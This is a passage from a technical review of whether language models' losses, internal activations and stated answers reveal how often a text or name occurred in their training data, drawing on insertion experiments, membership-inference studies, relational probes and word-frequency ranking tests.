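A model can also memorize a passage after a single exposure. Duan and colleagues followed complex passages that occurred only once in deduplicated data. Some passages that the model failed to reproduce at one snapshot reappeared in its output at a later one, without further training on them. Small random changes to the parameters could also bring such passages back. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes highly repeated memorized passages from rare ones. A model can therefore reproduce a passage whether it saw it once or a thousand times, and its failure to reproduce a passage doesn't show that the passage was absent from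 the training data.

### Texts inserted a known number of times

In natural data, text that appears many times is often also famous or formulaic. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, separated the number of copies from these traits by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data. They removed existing matches from the corpus and then chose at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The table shows the AUC for separating the inserted texts from similar ones left out, using the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model.

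| Copies | Passages from unpopular books | Biographies | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy is almost undetectable here, while 64 copies are detectable nearly every time. The 1-billion-parameter model memorized passages from popular books no more easily than passages from other books, and the larger model did so only slightly more easily. Repeated exposure can therefore leave a strong trace even when a text isn't famous.

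However, the same loss does not always correspond to the same number of copies. A given number of copies had a weaker effect on a model trained on 500 billion tokens than on one trained on 100 billion. Models also did not retain texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but memorized more than usual when all the copies came in the last quarter. To recover a count from a loss, an outsider would need to know the size of the corpus and roughly when the copies appeared.

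Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of a single exposure more precisely. They re-ran the midtraining stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and replaced 0.135% of its tokens with new documents. They chose these documents by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. The official model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, provided the baseline losses.

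One exposure raised the average log probability of a previously unseen document by 0.022 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. An outsider could use such a relationship to estimate a count, but it holds for averages, and individual documents vary widely. Even with the official model for comparison, the AUC for detecting a single exposure was 0.767. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Detecting most inserted papers at that error rate required between four and eight exposures.

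The experiment also showed that other influences can easily hide a document's own effect. Papers from the arXiv repository gained 0.042 per token compared with the official model even when Banaei and colleagues had never inserted them, apparently because training on other arXiv papers made the whole genre easier to predict. One exposure to a paper itself added only 0.023.

### Why membership tests fail on ordinary text

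Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest method labels a text a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. But loss depends far more on the text itself than on whether the model was trained on it. An unseen legal disclaimer might have a loss of 1 and a poem from the training data a loss of 4, while training on a text once might change its loss by only 0.02.

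Some methods try to correct for how predictable the text is. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts half the entropy of the model's prediction from the loss at each token. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If all the remaining probability is on one other word, the entropy is also 0.69 and the corrected score is 0.35. If the remainder is spread evenly over a thousand words, the entropy is 4.15 and the score is −1.38. The lower score counts as stronger evidence that the text was in the training data, because the model gave the correct word a high probability where many other words were possible.

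Across five models, this method, which also ignores repeated tokens, raised the average AUC from 0.645 to 0.696 on Wikipedia texts and from 0.589 to 0.628 on Stack Exchange posts. In both sets, the texts that were in the training data are older than those that were not, so part of any success may come from differences in topic or style between older and newer text.

Another approach requires more computation because it trains many comparison models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models on random subsets of web text. For each text, they compared the loss of the model under test with the losses of models that had trained on the text and models that had not. In models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters that saw their data once, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to just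 under 0.70. Repeating the data raised the AUC for one model from 0.57 to 0.80 over ten passes.

Membership in the training data and memorization turned out to be largely separate signals. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Yet the model was very unlikely to reproduce any of them. It would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing even the easiest one.

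Near-copies also make it harder to infer the number of copies from loss, because they affect loss but an exact-match count leaves them out. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models on news articles, many of which exist in several slightly different versions. They set their test to flag 1% of unseen articles as training data when no similar version was in the training set. When a similar version was there, the test flagged 99.7% of unseen articles. Paraphrases with little shared wording had a much smaller effect. Loss still distinguished articles with some version in the training data from those with none, with an AUC of 0.98.

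### Sentences with exact counts

Nik Khah replaced the usual yes-or-no label with the number of exact copies of each sentence in both OLMo-mix-1124 and the Pile, counted with the infini-gram index. Most of the sentences came from six novels, including *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. The samples left out the first and last tenth of each book because an earlier attempt with opening lines had reached an AUC of 0.90 on loss alone, and famous openings are among the easiest texts for a model to predict.

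A separate set contained 12 famous lines, including some of these openings as well as quotations from *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address. Their median count in OLMo-mix was 1,192 copies, whereas the sentences from the middle of novels typically had tens of copies.

The test also needed sentences that the models had not seen. For most of these, Nik Khah took a real sentence, replaced one word with a near-synonym ("house" with "cottage", for example) and kept the result only if the index found no copies. Two of the twelve edited famous lines were variants that people had already written. The first batch from the novels had 162 members and 115 non-members. Of the non-members, 102 were edited sentences and 13 were unedited sentences with no copies in the index.

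The table gives the AUC for the loss of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

| Member sentences | Non-member sentences | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| From novels, 1 to 9 copies | edits and zero-count sentences | 0.66 |
| From novels, 10 to 99 copies | edits and zero-count sentences | 0.59 |
| From novels, 100 to 999 copies | edits and zero-count sentences | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median 1,192 copies | one-word edits | 0.83 |
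| The same famous lines | newly written modern prose | 0.94 |

The AUC falls slightly over the first three rows, though it should rise if loss reflected the number of copies. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the safest reading is no difference. The trace seems to appear at around a thousand copies, but the score of 0.83 is based on only 12 famous lines and 10 edits, and its 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98.

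The last row shows how much the comparison sentences matter, because it changes only the non-members and keeps the same famous lines as the row above. The new sentences differ from the famous lines in style, and unlike the edits, they don't overlap almost completely with a famous line. Nik Khah's data cannot separate these two explanations for the change in results.

### What a one-word edit measures

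The edits are also flawed. Nik Khah could directly compare the original and edited versions of 92 of the novel sentences. At every model size, the original had the lower loss in at least 92% of these pairs. The difference was typically about 0.4 per token, which makes each token in the original about 1.5 times as probable on average.

The gap did not clearly depend on the number of copies, so it is weaker evidence of memory than it looks. In the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, it was about as large for sentences with one copy as for sentences with a hundred. A better explanation is that the author's word usually fits the sentence better than a substitute. For example, Jane Austen wrote "quite a week", and "rather a week" is less natural English whether or not a model has trained on the novel.

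A detector that chose the original from each pair would be right more than nine times in ten, but it would measure fluency rather than exposure. Multiple-choice tests for copyrighted books can have the same problem if the wrong options are reworded versions of the true passage. Wei and colleagues avoided it by taking two existing paraphrases and choosing at random which one to insert, so the inserted version was not systematically more natural than the other.

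The 13 unedited non-members support this explanation. Their median loss was 3.64, compared with 4.23 for the members and 4.50 for the edits. Excluding them raises the overall AUC for the novels from 0.60 to 0.63, which implies that the AUC against those 13 alone was below 0.5. Thirteen sentences are too few to be strong evidence, however. Some may also be members, since the model may have trained on reprints that the exact-match count misses.

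### One sentence, two training corpora

Nik Khah measured the loss on each sentence with both an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size, which avoids comparing different sentences. This works because sentence counts in OLMo 2's training data, OLMo-mix, barely agree with those in Pythia's, the Pile. The rank correlation was 0.15 across 747 sentences from novels. One *Moby Dick* sentence appeared about a hundred times in OLMo-mix and ten times in the Pile, while a Sherlock Holmes sentence appeared 5 and 14 times, respectively.

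A simple model shows what the comparison achieves. Let d be the difficulty of a sentence, t the general ease or difficulty that a model family has with a particular book, n the number of copies, and b the effect of exposure. The losses are then

loss in OLMo 2 = d + t(OLMo) − b × log n(OLMo)

loss in Pythia = d + t(Pythia) − b × log n(Pile).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

loss difference = [t(OLMo) − t(Pythia)] − b × [log n(OLMo) − log n(Pile)].

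The difficulty of the sentence cancels out, as does anything else that affects both models equally, such as length and topic. If exposure lowers loss, b is positive, and the loss difference should fall as the difference in log counts rises.

The book term could still bias the result. Suppose OLMo 2 predicts Melville's prose better than Pythia does for reasons unrelated to copies, and OLMo-mix also holds more copies of Melville. In a comparison across books, this would look like an effect of exposure. Nik Khah therefore subtracted each book's average from both differences, so that each sentence was compared only with others from the same novel.

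For example, suppose one sentence from a novel has 100 copies in OLMo-mix and 10 in the Pile, with losses of 3.0 in OLMo 2 and 3.2 in Pythia. Another has 20 copies in each corpus and a loss of 4.5 in both models. The evidence is OLMo 2's loss minus Pythia's, which is −0.2 for the first sentence and 0 for the second, in favour of the model with more exposure to the first sentence. The first sentence's lower loss in both models is not evidence.

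Within books, the rank correlation between the two differences was −0.084 for OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Nik Khah shuffled the loss differences within each book 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce a correlation at least as strong, and 1.6% of the shuffles did. For OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 12B, the correlation was −0.065, and 6.7% of the shuffles produced one at least as strong. Both correlations have the expected sign, but exposure explains less than 1% of the variation in the loss differences.

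Between books, the correlations were much stronger, at −0.94 and −0.49. But they are based on only six points, one for each novel. They also did not grow with model size, although memorization should. It is at least as plausible that the two families generally differ in how well they predict certain authors. Without the adjustment for books, the study would have reported a much larger effect of exposure.

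The design has limits that could hide a stronger relationship. The two model families split text into tokens differently, and the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of this difference. The counts also miss near-copies and OLMo 2's midtraining data, and such errors generally push correlations towards zero. The larger models ran at reduced numerical precision, which adds noise to their losses and makes the weaker result at 13 billion parameters hard to interpret. Researchers could apply the same two-corpus comparison to models' stated answers about frequency.

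### Where exposure and fame coincide

These results make it hard to infer exposure from loss. Exposure has only a faint effect on loss for sentences whose frequency differs between the two corpora. The effect becomes strong at around a thousand copies, but sentences with that many copies are famous and common in both corpora. All 12 famous lines were more common in OLMo-mix, and the ratio between their two counts varied about sixfold from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile, compared with 27-fold for the novel sentences. A low loss on a famous line could come from the number of copies or from anything else that goes with being famous.

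One result suggests the problem may ease with larger models. For the 12 famous lines, the gap between original and edit grew from 0.55 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.79 at 7 billion and 0.93 at 13 billion. When Nik Khah combined the famous and novel sentences, the gap rose with the number of copies only in the 13-billion model, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Every model was given the same lines, so their fame alone cannot explain why only the largest showed this pattern. But this is at most a hint, because it rests on 12 lines and one model.

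Nik Khah also names controlled insertion as a way out of the dilemma, and the *Hubble* models provide it. In those models, 64 copies gave nearly perfect detection, which seems to conflict with the flat region. Part of the difference is due to dilution, since 64 copies in 500 billion tokens are proportionally equal to about 500 copies in the 3.9 trillion tokens of OLMo-mix. The *Hubble* model was also much larger than the one behind the table of sentence scores. It was tested on whole passages and biographies, whereas Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words, which have few tokens over which to average out noise.

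The insertions show that exposure alone can produce a strong trace. They don't solve the problem for texts that weren't deliberately inserted, because those texts have no randomly chosen, equally famous counterpart to compare them with. Banaei and colleagues point to a partial solution, pooling the evidence from many texts. With 13 matched pairs of documents, their comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a single exposure to the inserted half. However, this requires a very similar model that did not train on the documents, and unseen documents from the same source.

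### Completing text that researchers removed

A word-for-word completion seems to be stronger evidence than a low loss that a model was trained on a passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by training a model, finding passages it could complete, deleting them from the training data and training a new model from scratch. Each passage was 50 tokens long, and the model had to produce the second half when given the first. The main model had 1.6 billion parameters and completed about 150,000 passages.

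After the researchers deleted every exact copy, the new model still completed up to 40% of the passages. They searched the original data for text similar to a random sample of the completed passages and found near-copies of every one. Under their strictest filter, which deleted any stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the model still completed about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

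The researchers also produced the effect deliberately. They took recent texts, such as a blog post about a quantum computing chip, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, for example by replacing every second token with a random one. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the original texts, although its training data never contained two consecutive tokens of that text unaltered.

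A model can therefore complete a text perfectly even when the exact count is zero. In most of the natural cases, the model had still trained on nearly the same text, so the completion was evidence of exposure in a broader sense. This makes the strong side of the dilemma harder to interpret, because famous lines circulate in many variants, such as the two "edits" that people had already written. A model's low loss on a line may be partly due to versions that the index does not count.

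### Membership signals inside the network

Ordinary sentences leave only a faint trace in a model's output, but the trace may be stronger inside the model. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in models' internal activations that a text had been in the training data. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that relies on a weighted sum of the activations. For one 7-billion-parameter model, a probe separated older Wikipedia texts, which could have been in the training data, from newer ones with an AUC of up to 0.78. It did much better than a classifier that used only word statistics. But activations can represent a text's topic and period in more detail than word statistics do, so the difference in dates may still have helped the probe.

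The probes did much worse on post-training data, where looking inside the network did not make membership easy to detect. Dai and colleagues compared conversations from the post-training data of Tülu 3, another open model, with held-out conversations. The AUC reached only 0.55 for one collection and 0.61 for the other.

They then distinguished the information a layer contains from the information the model uses. Suppose that predicting each next token from overall token frequencies alone gives a loss of 7, a probe trained on one layer's activations gives 3, and the model's own output step, applied directly to that layer, gives 5. The layer then contains 4 units of decodable information about the next token, but the output step can use only 2 of them.

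Dai and colleagues tracked both quantities while training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions increased both quantities more for problems in the training set than for other problems. A reinforcement-learning method designed to reveal which problems were in the training set instead made the output step worse at using the information overall, but less so for problems the model had trained on. By the last layer, the output step's use of the information showed a relative advantage of about 0.2 per token for those problems, while the decodable information showed no comparable difference.

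Further training can thus change how much of a membership signal reaches the output without much changing what the activations contain. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They found that its behaviour on the training problems could change without a matching improvement in membership tests based on probability. A weak trace in the loss therefore doesn't rule out a stronger one elsewhere in the network. But these experiments test whether a text was in the training data, and the same dilemma would apply to a probe for the number of copies unless its test items included obscure texts with many copies or famous ones with few.

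## Whether frequency can be read from a model's internal activations

After every layer, a model has several thousand activations for each token it has read. This is far more information than one loss per token, and some of it never affects the output.

The most developed attempt to recover actual counts measures how simply the model gets from a subject, such as France, to a fact about it, rather than looking for a number stored in the activations.

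### Facts as linear maps

When a model reads "The capital of France is", the middle-layer activations at "France" contain information about the country, and the last-layer activations at the end of the prompt determine the prediction, "Paris". For some relations, a single linear map approximates the complicated computation between the two. The map that turns the activations for France into activations that predict "Paris" also turns those for Japan into activations that predict "Tokyo".

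*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied an older idea, the linear relational embedding, to find such maps. Let s be the activations at the subject, o the final activations that produce the answer, and F the model's own computation. The approximation is

o = F(s) ≈ βWs + b.

W is a grid of weights, so each number in the result is a weighted sum of the numbers in s. The list b is the same for every subject in the relation. The number β strengthens the effect of the subject, which the basic method underestimates.

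W and b are calculated by averaging linear approximations of F at several points. Suppose that s and o were single numbers and that F(s) = s². The tangent line, the best straight-line approximation near a point, is 4s − 4 at s = 2 and 8s − 16 at s = 4. The average of the two is 6s − 10. At s = 3 this line gives 8, close to the true value of 9, but at s = 10 it gives 50, when the true value is 100. For a language model, researchers do the same in thousands of dimensions, using about eight example subjects. The map works well only if the model processes all the subjects in much the same way.

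Two scores measure how well the map works. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map gives the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer is correct. Causality is the share of successful edits when researchers use the map in reverse to change the model's answer. For example, they edit the activations for Miles Davis and check whether the model now predicts that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. Causality is the safer measure, because a map can easily score high on faithfulness if the model gives the same answer for every subject.

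### Common facts have better maps

Merullo and colleagues tested whether these maps work better for facts that were common in training. They used 24 relations, such as a country's largest city or a person's mother. For OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they searched the training batches and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, using eight snapshots taken after 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They didn't have the training batches for GPT-J, so they counted documents in the Pile that contained both.

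The average co-occurrence count of a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality, compared with 0.66 for the count of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone. Causality was typically above 0.9 once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. It made little difference when in training a relation passed this threshold. Relations that passed it within the first 41 billion tokens, about 2% of training, usually had a good map already.

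Given this threshold, a poor map suggests that the pairs were rare. But some rarer relations had good maps too, so a good map doesn't show that the pairs were common.

A model can also know facts without having a good map for them. Given five examples, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Causality for this relation was 44%, so the maps carry information that accuracy alone does not.

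Merullo and colleagues compare relations that differ in much more than frequency, such as a country's largest city and a star's constellation. They do not claim that co-occurrence causes good maps, since showing this would require training models on altered corpora.

### Predicting counts from the maps

Merullo and colleagues then tried to predict counts from the model's behaviour. They used a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees that each split the inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. One version used only the log probability of the correct answer and the model's accuracy on the prompt. Another also used faithfulness, causality and two related scores. They fitted the forest on all but one relation and tested it on the names in the remaining one.

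For objects, such as "The Beatles" in a question about John Lennon's band, the version with the map scores came within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, about 30 percentage points more often than the version without them. Its mean error was 2.1 in natural-log units, which means an estimate too high or too low by a factor of about 8. Without the map scores, the mean error was 4.2, or a factor of about 67.

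If a model's training corpus is secret, outsiders have no counts on which to fit a predictor. Merullo and colleagues therefore fitted one on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J, and vice versa, adjusting for the different amounts of training text. The table shows the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Predicted count | Fitted on | Tested on | Map scores | Log probability and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
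|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | OLMo | GPT-J | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Object | GPT-J | OLMo | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Subject–object pair | OLMo | GPT-J | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Subject–object pair | GPT-J | OLMo | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The map scores clearly help to predict object counts in GPT-J. For OLMo, the gain is 8 points, less than the reported spread of 12 points around the score. For pairs, the method does barely better than guessing the average count, and both score high because the pairs have such similar counts.

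This is compatible with the earlier finding that co-occurrence was the count most closely related to the maps, because that correlation was between averages for whole relations. A relation's average doesn't show which of its pairs are common.

The predictor also gives inconsistent estimates for the same name. Princess Diana is the answer to two questions in the test, one about Prince William's mother and one about Prince Harry's. Her name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the subject was William and 131 when it was Harry, too low by factors of about 5 and about 207. An estimate of how often her name occurred should not depend on which son the question mentions, so the estimates must partly reflect how the model handles each mother–son pair.

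Other estimates were much better. The predictor estimated 2,986,989 occurrences for Australia, whose true count was 3,582,602, and 59 for Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, whose true count was 48. But it estimated 974,550 for the constellation Boötes, which occurs 2,817 times.

The transfer test doesn't separate exposure from fame, either. Australia is famous and also common in any large English corpus, so a predictor that measured only fame would transfer well between models. Applying Nik Khah's comparison of two corpora to names would be a better test.

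### Frequency or salience

A later study, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the maps measure something related to frequency but distinct from it. The researchers fitted maps for 28 relations in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They also built a tool that estimates which words a subject's activations make the model likely to produce. The tool uses only the neutral prompt "X is known for" and has no information about the relation or its answers.

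The higher this tool ranked the model's answers, the more faithful the relation's map was, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across relations. The correlation with faithfulness was 0.57 for object frequency, 0.46 for co-occurrence and 0.14 for subject frequency. These figures aren't directly comparable with Merullo and colleagues' 0.82, because Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, used rank correlations, and counted exact names in whole documents without aliases.

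Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a map works when the answer is salient, meaning the subject's activations readily lead to it. Frequent co-occurrence probably makes an answer more salient, but salience also depends on what else the model associates with the subject. A frequency estimate based on salience would therefore be too high for a rare but salient word such as "Vaduz".

They did find a sign that frequency matters within a single relation. They tested the map for capitals on 22 countries whose capitals the model knew. It gave the right answer for 7 of the 9 countries in the standard dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 they added, which are rarer in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, it gave "Paris". The samples are small, but the comparison keeps the relation fixed.

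The study also found problems in the dataset behind this research. Both the maps and the model's answers are scored on their first token. When asked where 91 people studied, the model answered "University" for 54 of them, and a map can match that without distinguishing one university from another. The maps for two relations about presidents at first appeared perfect because the map and the model both predicted a space before the year. The corrected scores were 0.74 and 0.79. The model also mainly associated the star "rho01 Cnc" with machining, apparently because "CNC" also stands for computerized numerical control.

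The map for people's mothers, the relation in the Princess Diana example, matched Olmo 3's own answers only 7% of the time. If the map works as badly in GPT-J, it is not surprising that the two estimates for her name disagree.

### Probes for frequency and familiarity

A more direct approach is to train a probe to predict frequency itself. For single tokens, even an accurate probe might reveal little about exposure, because activations also identify the token the model is reading. If each word in a small vocabulary had its own set of activations, a probe with enough examples could learn to score "time" high and "spleen" low, just as it could learn the number of letters in each word. The frequency information would then come from the probe's training labels, and the activations would only identify the word.

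One way to check whether a probe's success reflects exposure to training data is to run the same probe on the model before training, when its parameters are random. Anything the probe can predict at that stage does not come from exposure. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this control and randomly shuffled labels in a study that includes a probe for how common the next token is. It also distinguishes what the probe can predict from the frequency class of the token the model ranks first.

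Names of people and places are a harder test because a probe has to give sensible scores to names it wasn't trained on. Earlier work cited in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that names that appear more often in pretraining tend to produce activations that are larger overall. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a linear probe on four Polish models separated familiar names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00.

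Ranking real names by familiarity is much harder than telling them apart from invented ones. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 12 instruction-tuned models on invented names and on 1,440 real Polish names drawn evenly from ten levels of Wikipedia pageviews. Probes distinguished real names from invented ones in every model family. The probes' scores had an average rank correlation with pageviews of 0.28 to 0.57 in models adapted to Polish, but at most 0.11 in the Gemma and Qwen models.

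These correlations are with fame rather than exposure. But the names were equally famous whichever model was tested, so fame alone cannot explain why the probes graded them better in the Polish-adapted models. More exposure to Polish text is a natural explanation, although the model families also differ in other ways.

### A trace of training order

Activations can also reflect when a model learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on six datasets in turn, so that the training order was known. Each dataset contained questions and answers about a different group of people, drawn from 16,000 historical figures. Every person had an invented alias, such as a random string of letters, so nothing from pretraining could reveal the order.

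After the last stage, the researchers asked the model a new type of question about each alias and averaged the activations for each dataset. The six averages fell in the exact order of training along one direction in the activations. Nearly the same direction worked in separate runs with different aliases. A probe could tell whether an alias it had not trained on came from the first or the sixth dataset more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was less accurate at telling neighbouring stages apart.

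Differences in activation size or in the model's confidence did not seem to explain the trace. Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched the early and late aliases on each measure separately. At most token positions, this reduced the probe's accuracy no more than using a smaller random sample did. As expected, the probe did no better than guessing on a model trained on all six datasets mixed together from the start.

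This direction also carries some information about exposure. When the researchers trained on one dataset for 15 passes instead of 5, its average moved further towards the "recent" end. Data the model had not been trained on lay at the opposite end. Training on an old dataset again moved it to the most recent position. The direction therefore combines whether the model was trained on something, how recently and how much. An alias with many old exposures could have the same position as one with a few recent exposures.

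The signal of training order was also hard to remove. Another 30 passes over all the data in mixed order reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63%, still above chance. But the signal was linked mainly to aliases and much less to individual texts. When every alias appeared in both of two stages, with different questions in each, probes could identify a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed that signal entirely.

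Krasheninnikov and colleagues then tested whether a model could state this information. They took a model that had been trained on two datasets in sequence and fine-tuned it to say which stage an alias came from. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases held out from this fine-tuning. This shows that a model can learn to report a fact about its own training history that is not in any prompt. But the experiment concerned recent fine-tuning in small models, where each alias belonged to one stage, whereas pretraining spreads most names over the whole of training.

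### From decodable to reportable

Such results do not show that a model can report how common things were in its training data. Even if an outside probe can predict exposure from the activations, the activations may not contain that information. If they do, the model may still be unable to use it, or may be able to use it but not report it.

**An accurate probe may not be measuring exposure.** It may instead be detecting fame, salience or the identity of a token. This problem is smallest in the training-order experiment, because the researchers assigned aliases to datasets themselves and the aliases meant nothing outside the experiment. It is largest for names in natural text, where no study described here fully separates exposure from fame.

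**The information a predictor uses may not be available while the model answers a question.** In an extreme case, Merullo and colleagues obtained their predictor's inputs by running the model on several examples, calculating how small changes in the subject would affect the output, editing activations and recording which edits worked. A model answering "How common is the name Princess Diana?" performs none of these measurements. Its activations might contain some other sign of the count, but the predictor's success doesn't show that they do. A probe that reads activations from a single question avoids this problem.

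**The model may not use what the probe finds.** A probe can pick up a pattern that has no effect on later layers. To show that the model uses the pattern, researchers have to change it and observe a change in behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot claim that models use training order in normal operation. A high causality score shows that the model uses the activations edited by the map to answer "Who is his mother?", but not that it uses them to judge frequency.

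**The model may use information that it cannot put into words.** *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, found a direction in the activations for each word in the vocabulary that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. The part of a concept's activations that could be built from a few of these directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation.

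This small part had most of the influence on what the model said. In one test, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the small part with the corresponding part for another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in only 5%. A probe with access to all the activations could identify the concept from the remainder, even though the remainder has little effect on what the model says.

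In another experiment, this separation depended on the task. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no number appeared in the part of the activations linked to speech. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared there, and Claude answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same kind of swap did not change where Claude broke its lines.

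A model can therefore use some hidden information in its answers when a question calls for it. This makes accurate frequency reports possible in principle but is weak evidence that they occur, because the line was in the model's context and people often write about the length of text. By contrast, almost no training text states how often a name occurred in the model's own corpus, so training does little to teach the model to connect a trace of how often it saw a name with a stated count.

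The connection could arise indirectly if post-training rewards a model for saying it doesn't recognise an obscure name. The model may then learn to link low familiarity to words such as "I don't know", though the link may be loose. Brzezinka distinguishes a model's internal familiarity with a name from the policy that turns low familiarity into a refusal to answer. A name could be equally unfamiliar to two models, and one might answer while the other refuses.

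Fine-tuning can teach a model to report information encoded in its activations, as it did for training order. In that experiment, the researchers gave the model the correct stage for 12,800 aliases, then tested it on new ones. In effect, they trained a probe inside the model and had the model state the probe's output. The model's success shows that further training could make use of the information. It doesn't show that the model could have reported the information beforehand, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave as an open question.

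To report a count, a model would also need to learn how the strength of an internal signal corresponds to a number of occurrences. A signal that one name is more familiar than another could support a correct ranking without showing whether either name appeared a hundred times or a million. The *Hubble* experiments found that the same number of copies leaves a weaker trace when the training corpus is larger, so a conversion from strength to count that is right for one model might be wrong for another. The same model could therefore appear accurate when tested on rankings and inaccurate when tested on counts.

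## What models say when asked how common something is

The simplest way to test whether a model can report frequencies is to ask it how common something is and compare the answer with a count. For adjectives, a researcher could ask the model to estimate a rate ("How often does 'brisk' occur per million words?"), rank a list, choose the more common of two words, or name five common adjectives.

These tasks vary in difficulty. To give a number, a model needs a sense of scale as well as order, while to choose between two words it only has to judge which is more common. To name the most common adjectives, it has to pick them out of thousands, and each one it misses lowers its score. Random guessing picks the right word of a pair half the time but puts five words in the right order only once in 120 attempts on average.

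Most published tests have models estimate how common a word is in English, or how familiar or popular something is, rather than how often it appeared in their own training data. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that the answers match ordinary usage or public interest.

### Ranking words

*Corpora and AI / LLMs* (Davies, 2025) compares the answers of two chatbots with two large collections of English. COCA contains a billion words of American English, balanced across genres such as speech, fiction, newspapers and academic writing. iWeb contains 14 billion words from web pages. Davies's *Integrating AI / LLMs into English-Corpora.org* lists the chatbots' models as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now well out of date, and the training data for both is unpublished.

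In one test, the models received sets of five adjectives in alphabetical order and ranked the words in each set by how common they were. The words in a set differed widely in frequency. In one set, "similar" has rank 751 in COCA's frequency list, "silent" 2,424, "sticky" 6,983, "strenuous" 15,428 and "scanty" 31,312. GPT-4o ordered all five sets correctly, and Gemini made one mistake, putting "confident" ahead of "central". On five more sets, with words typical of fiction, academic writing or film dialogue, GPT-4o again made no mistakes and Gemini swapped two pairs.

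A harder test used 25 adjectives, five from each of five levels: near rank 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000. The models had to sort all 25 into the right levels. On average, GPT-4o was wrong by 0.72 levels and Gemini by 1.04. To interpret these figures, we need to know how far off random sorting would be. There are 25 combinations of true level and guessed level. Five of them match, eight differ by one level, six by two, four by three and two by four. The average error from guessing is therefore

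(5 × 0 + 8 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 25 = 1.6 levels.

GPT-4o's answers removed a little over half of this error, and Gemini's about a third. The rank correlations were 0.72 for GPT-4o (coincidentally the same figure as its average error) and 0.54 for Gemini. GPT-4o put 11 words at the right level and another 11 one level away. Its worst mistake was "constituent", which it put at the most common level although the adjective is near rank 40,000. The word is much more common as a noun, which may have affected the answer.

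Some of the error may come from differences between corpora, since a word near rank 30,000 in COCA could be near 40,000 in another. The test is also small, and Davies chose the words by hand. But it shows that the models could rank words by frequency to some extent, even among words most people rarely use.

### Naming words

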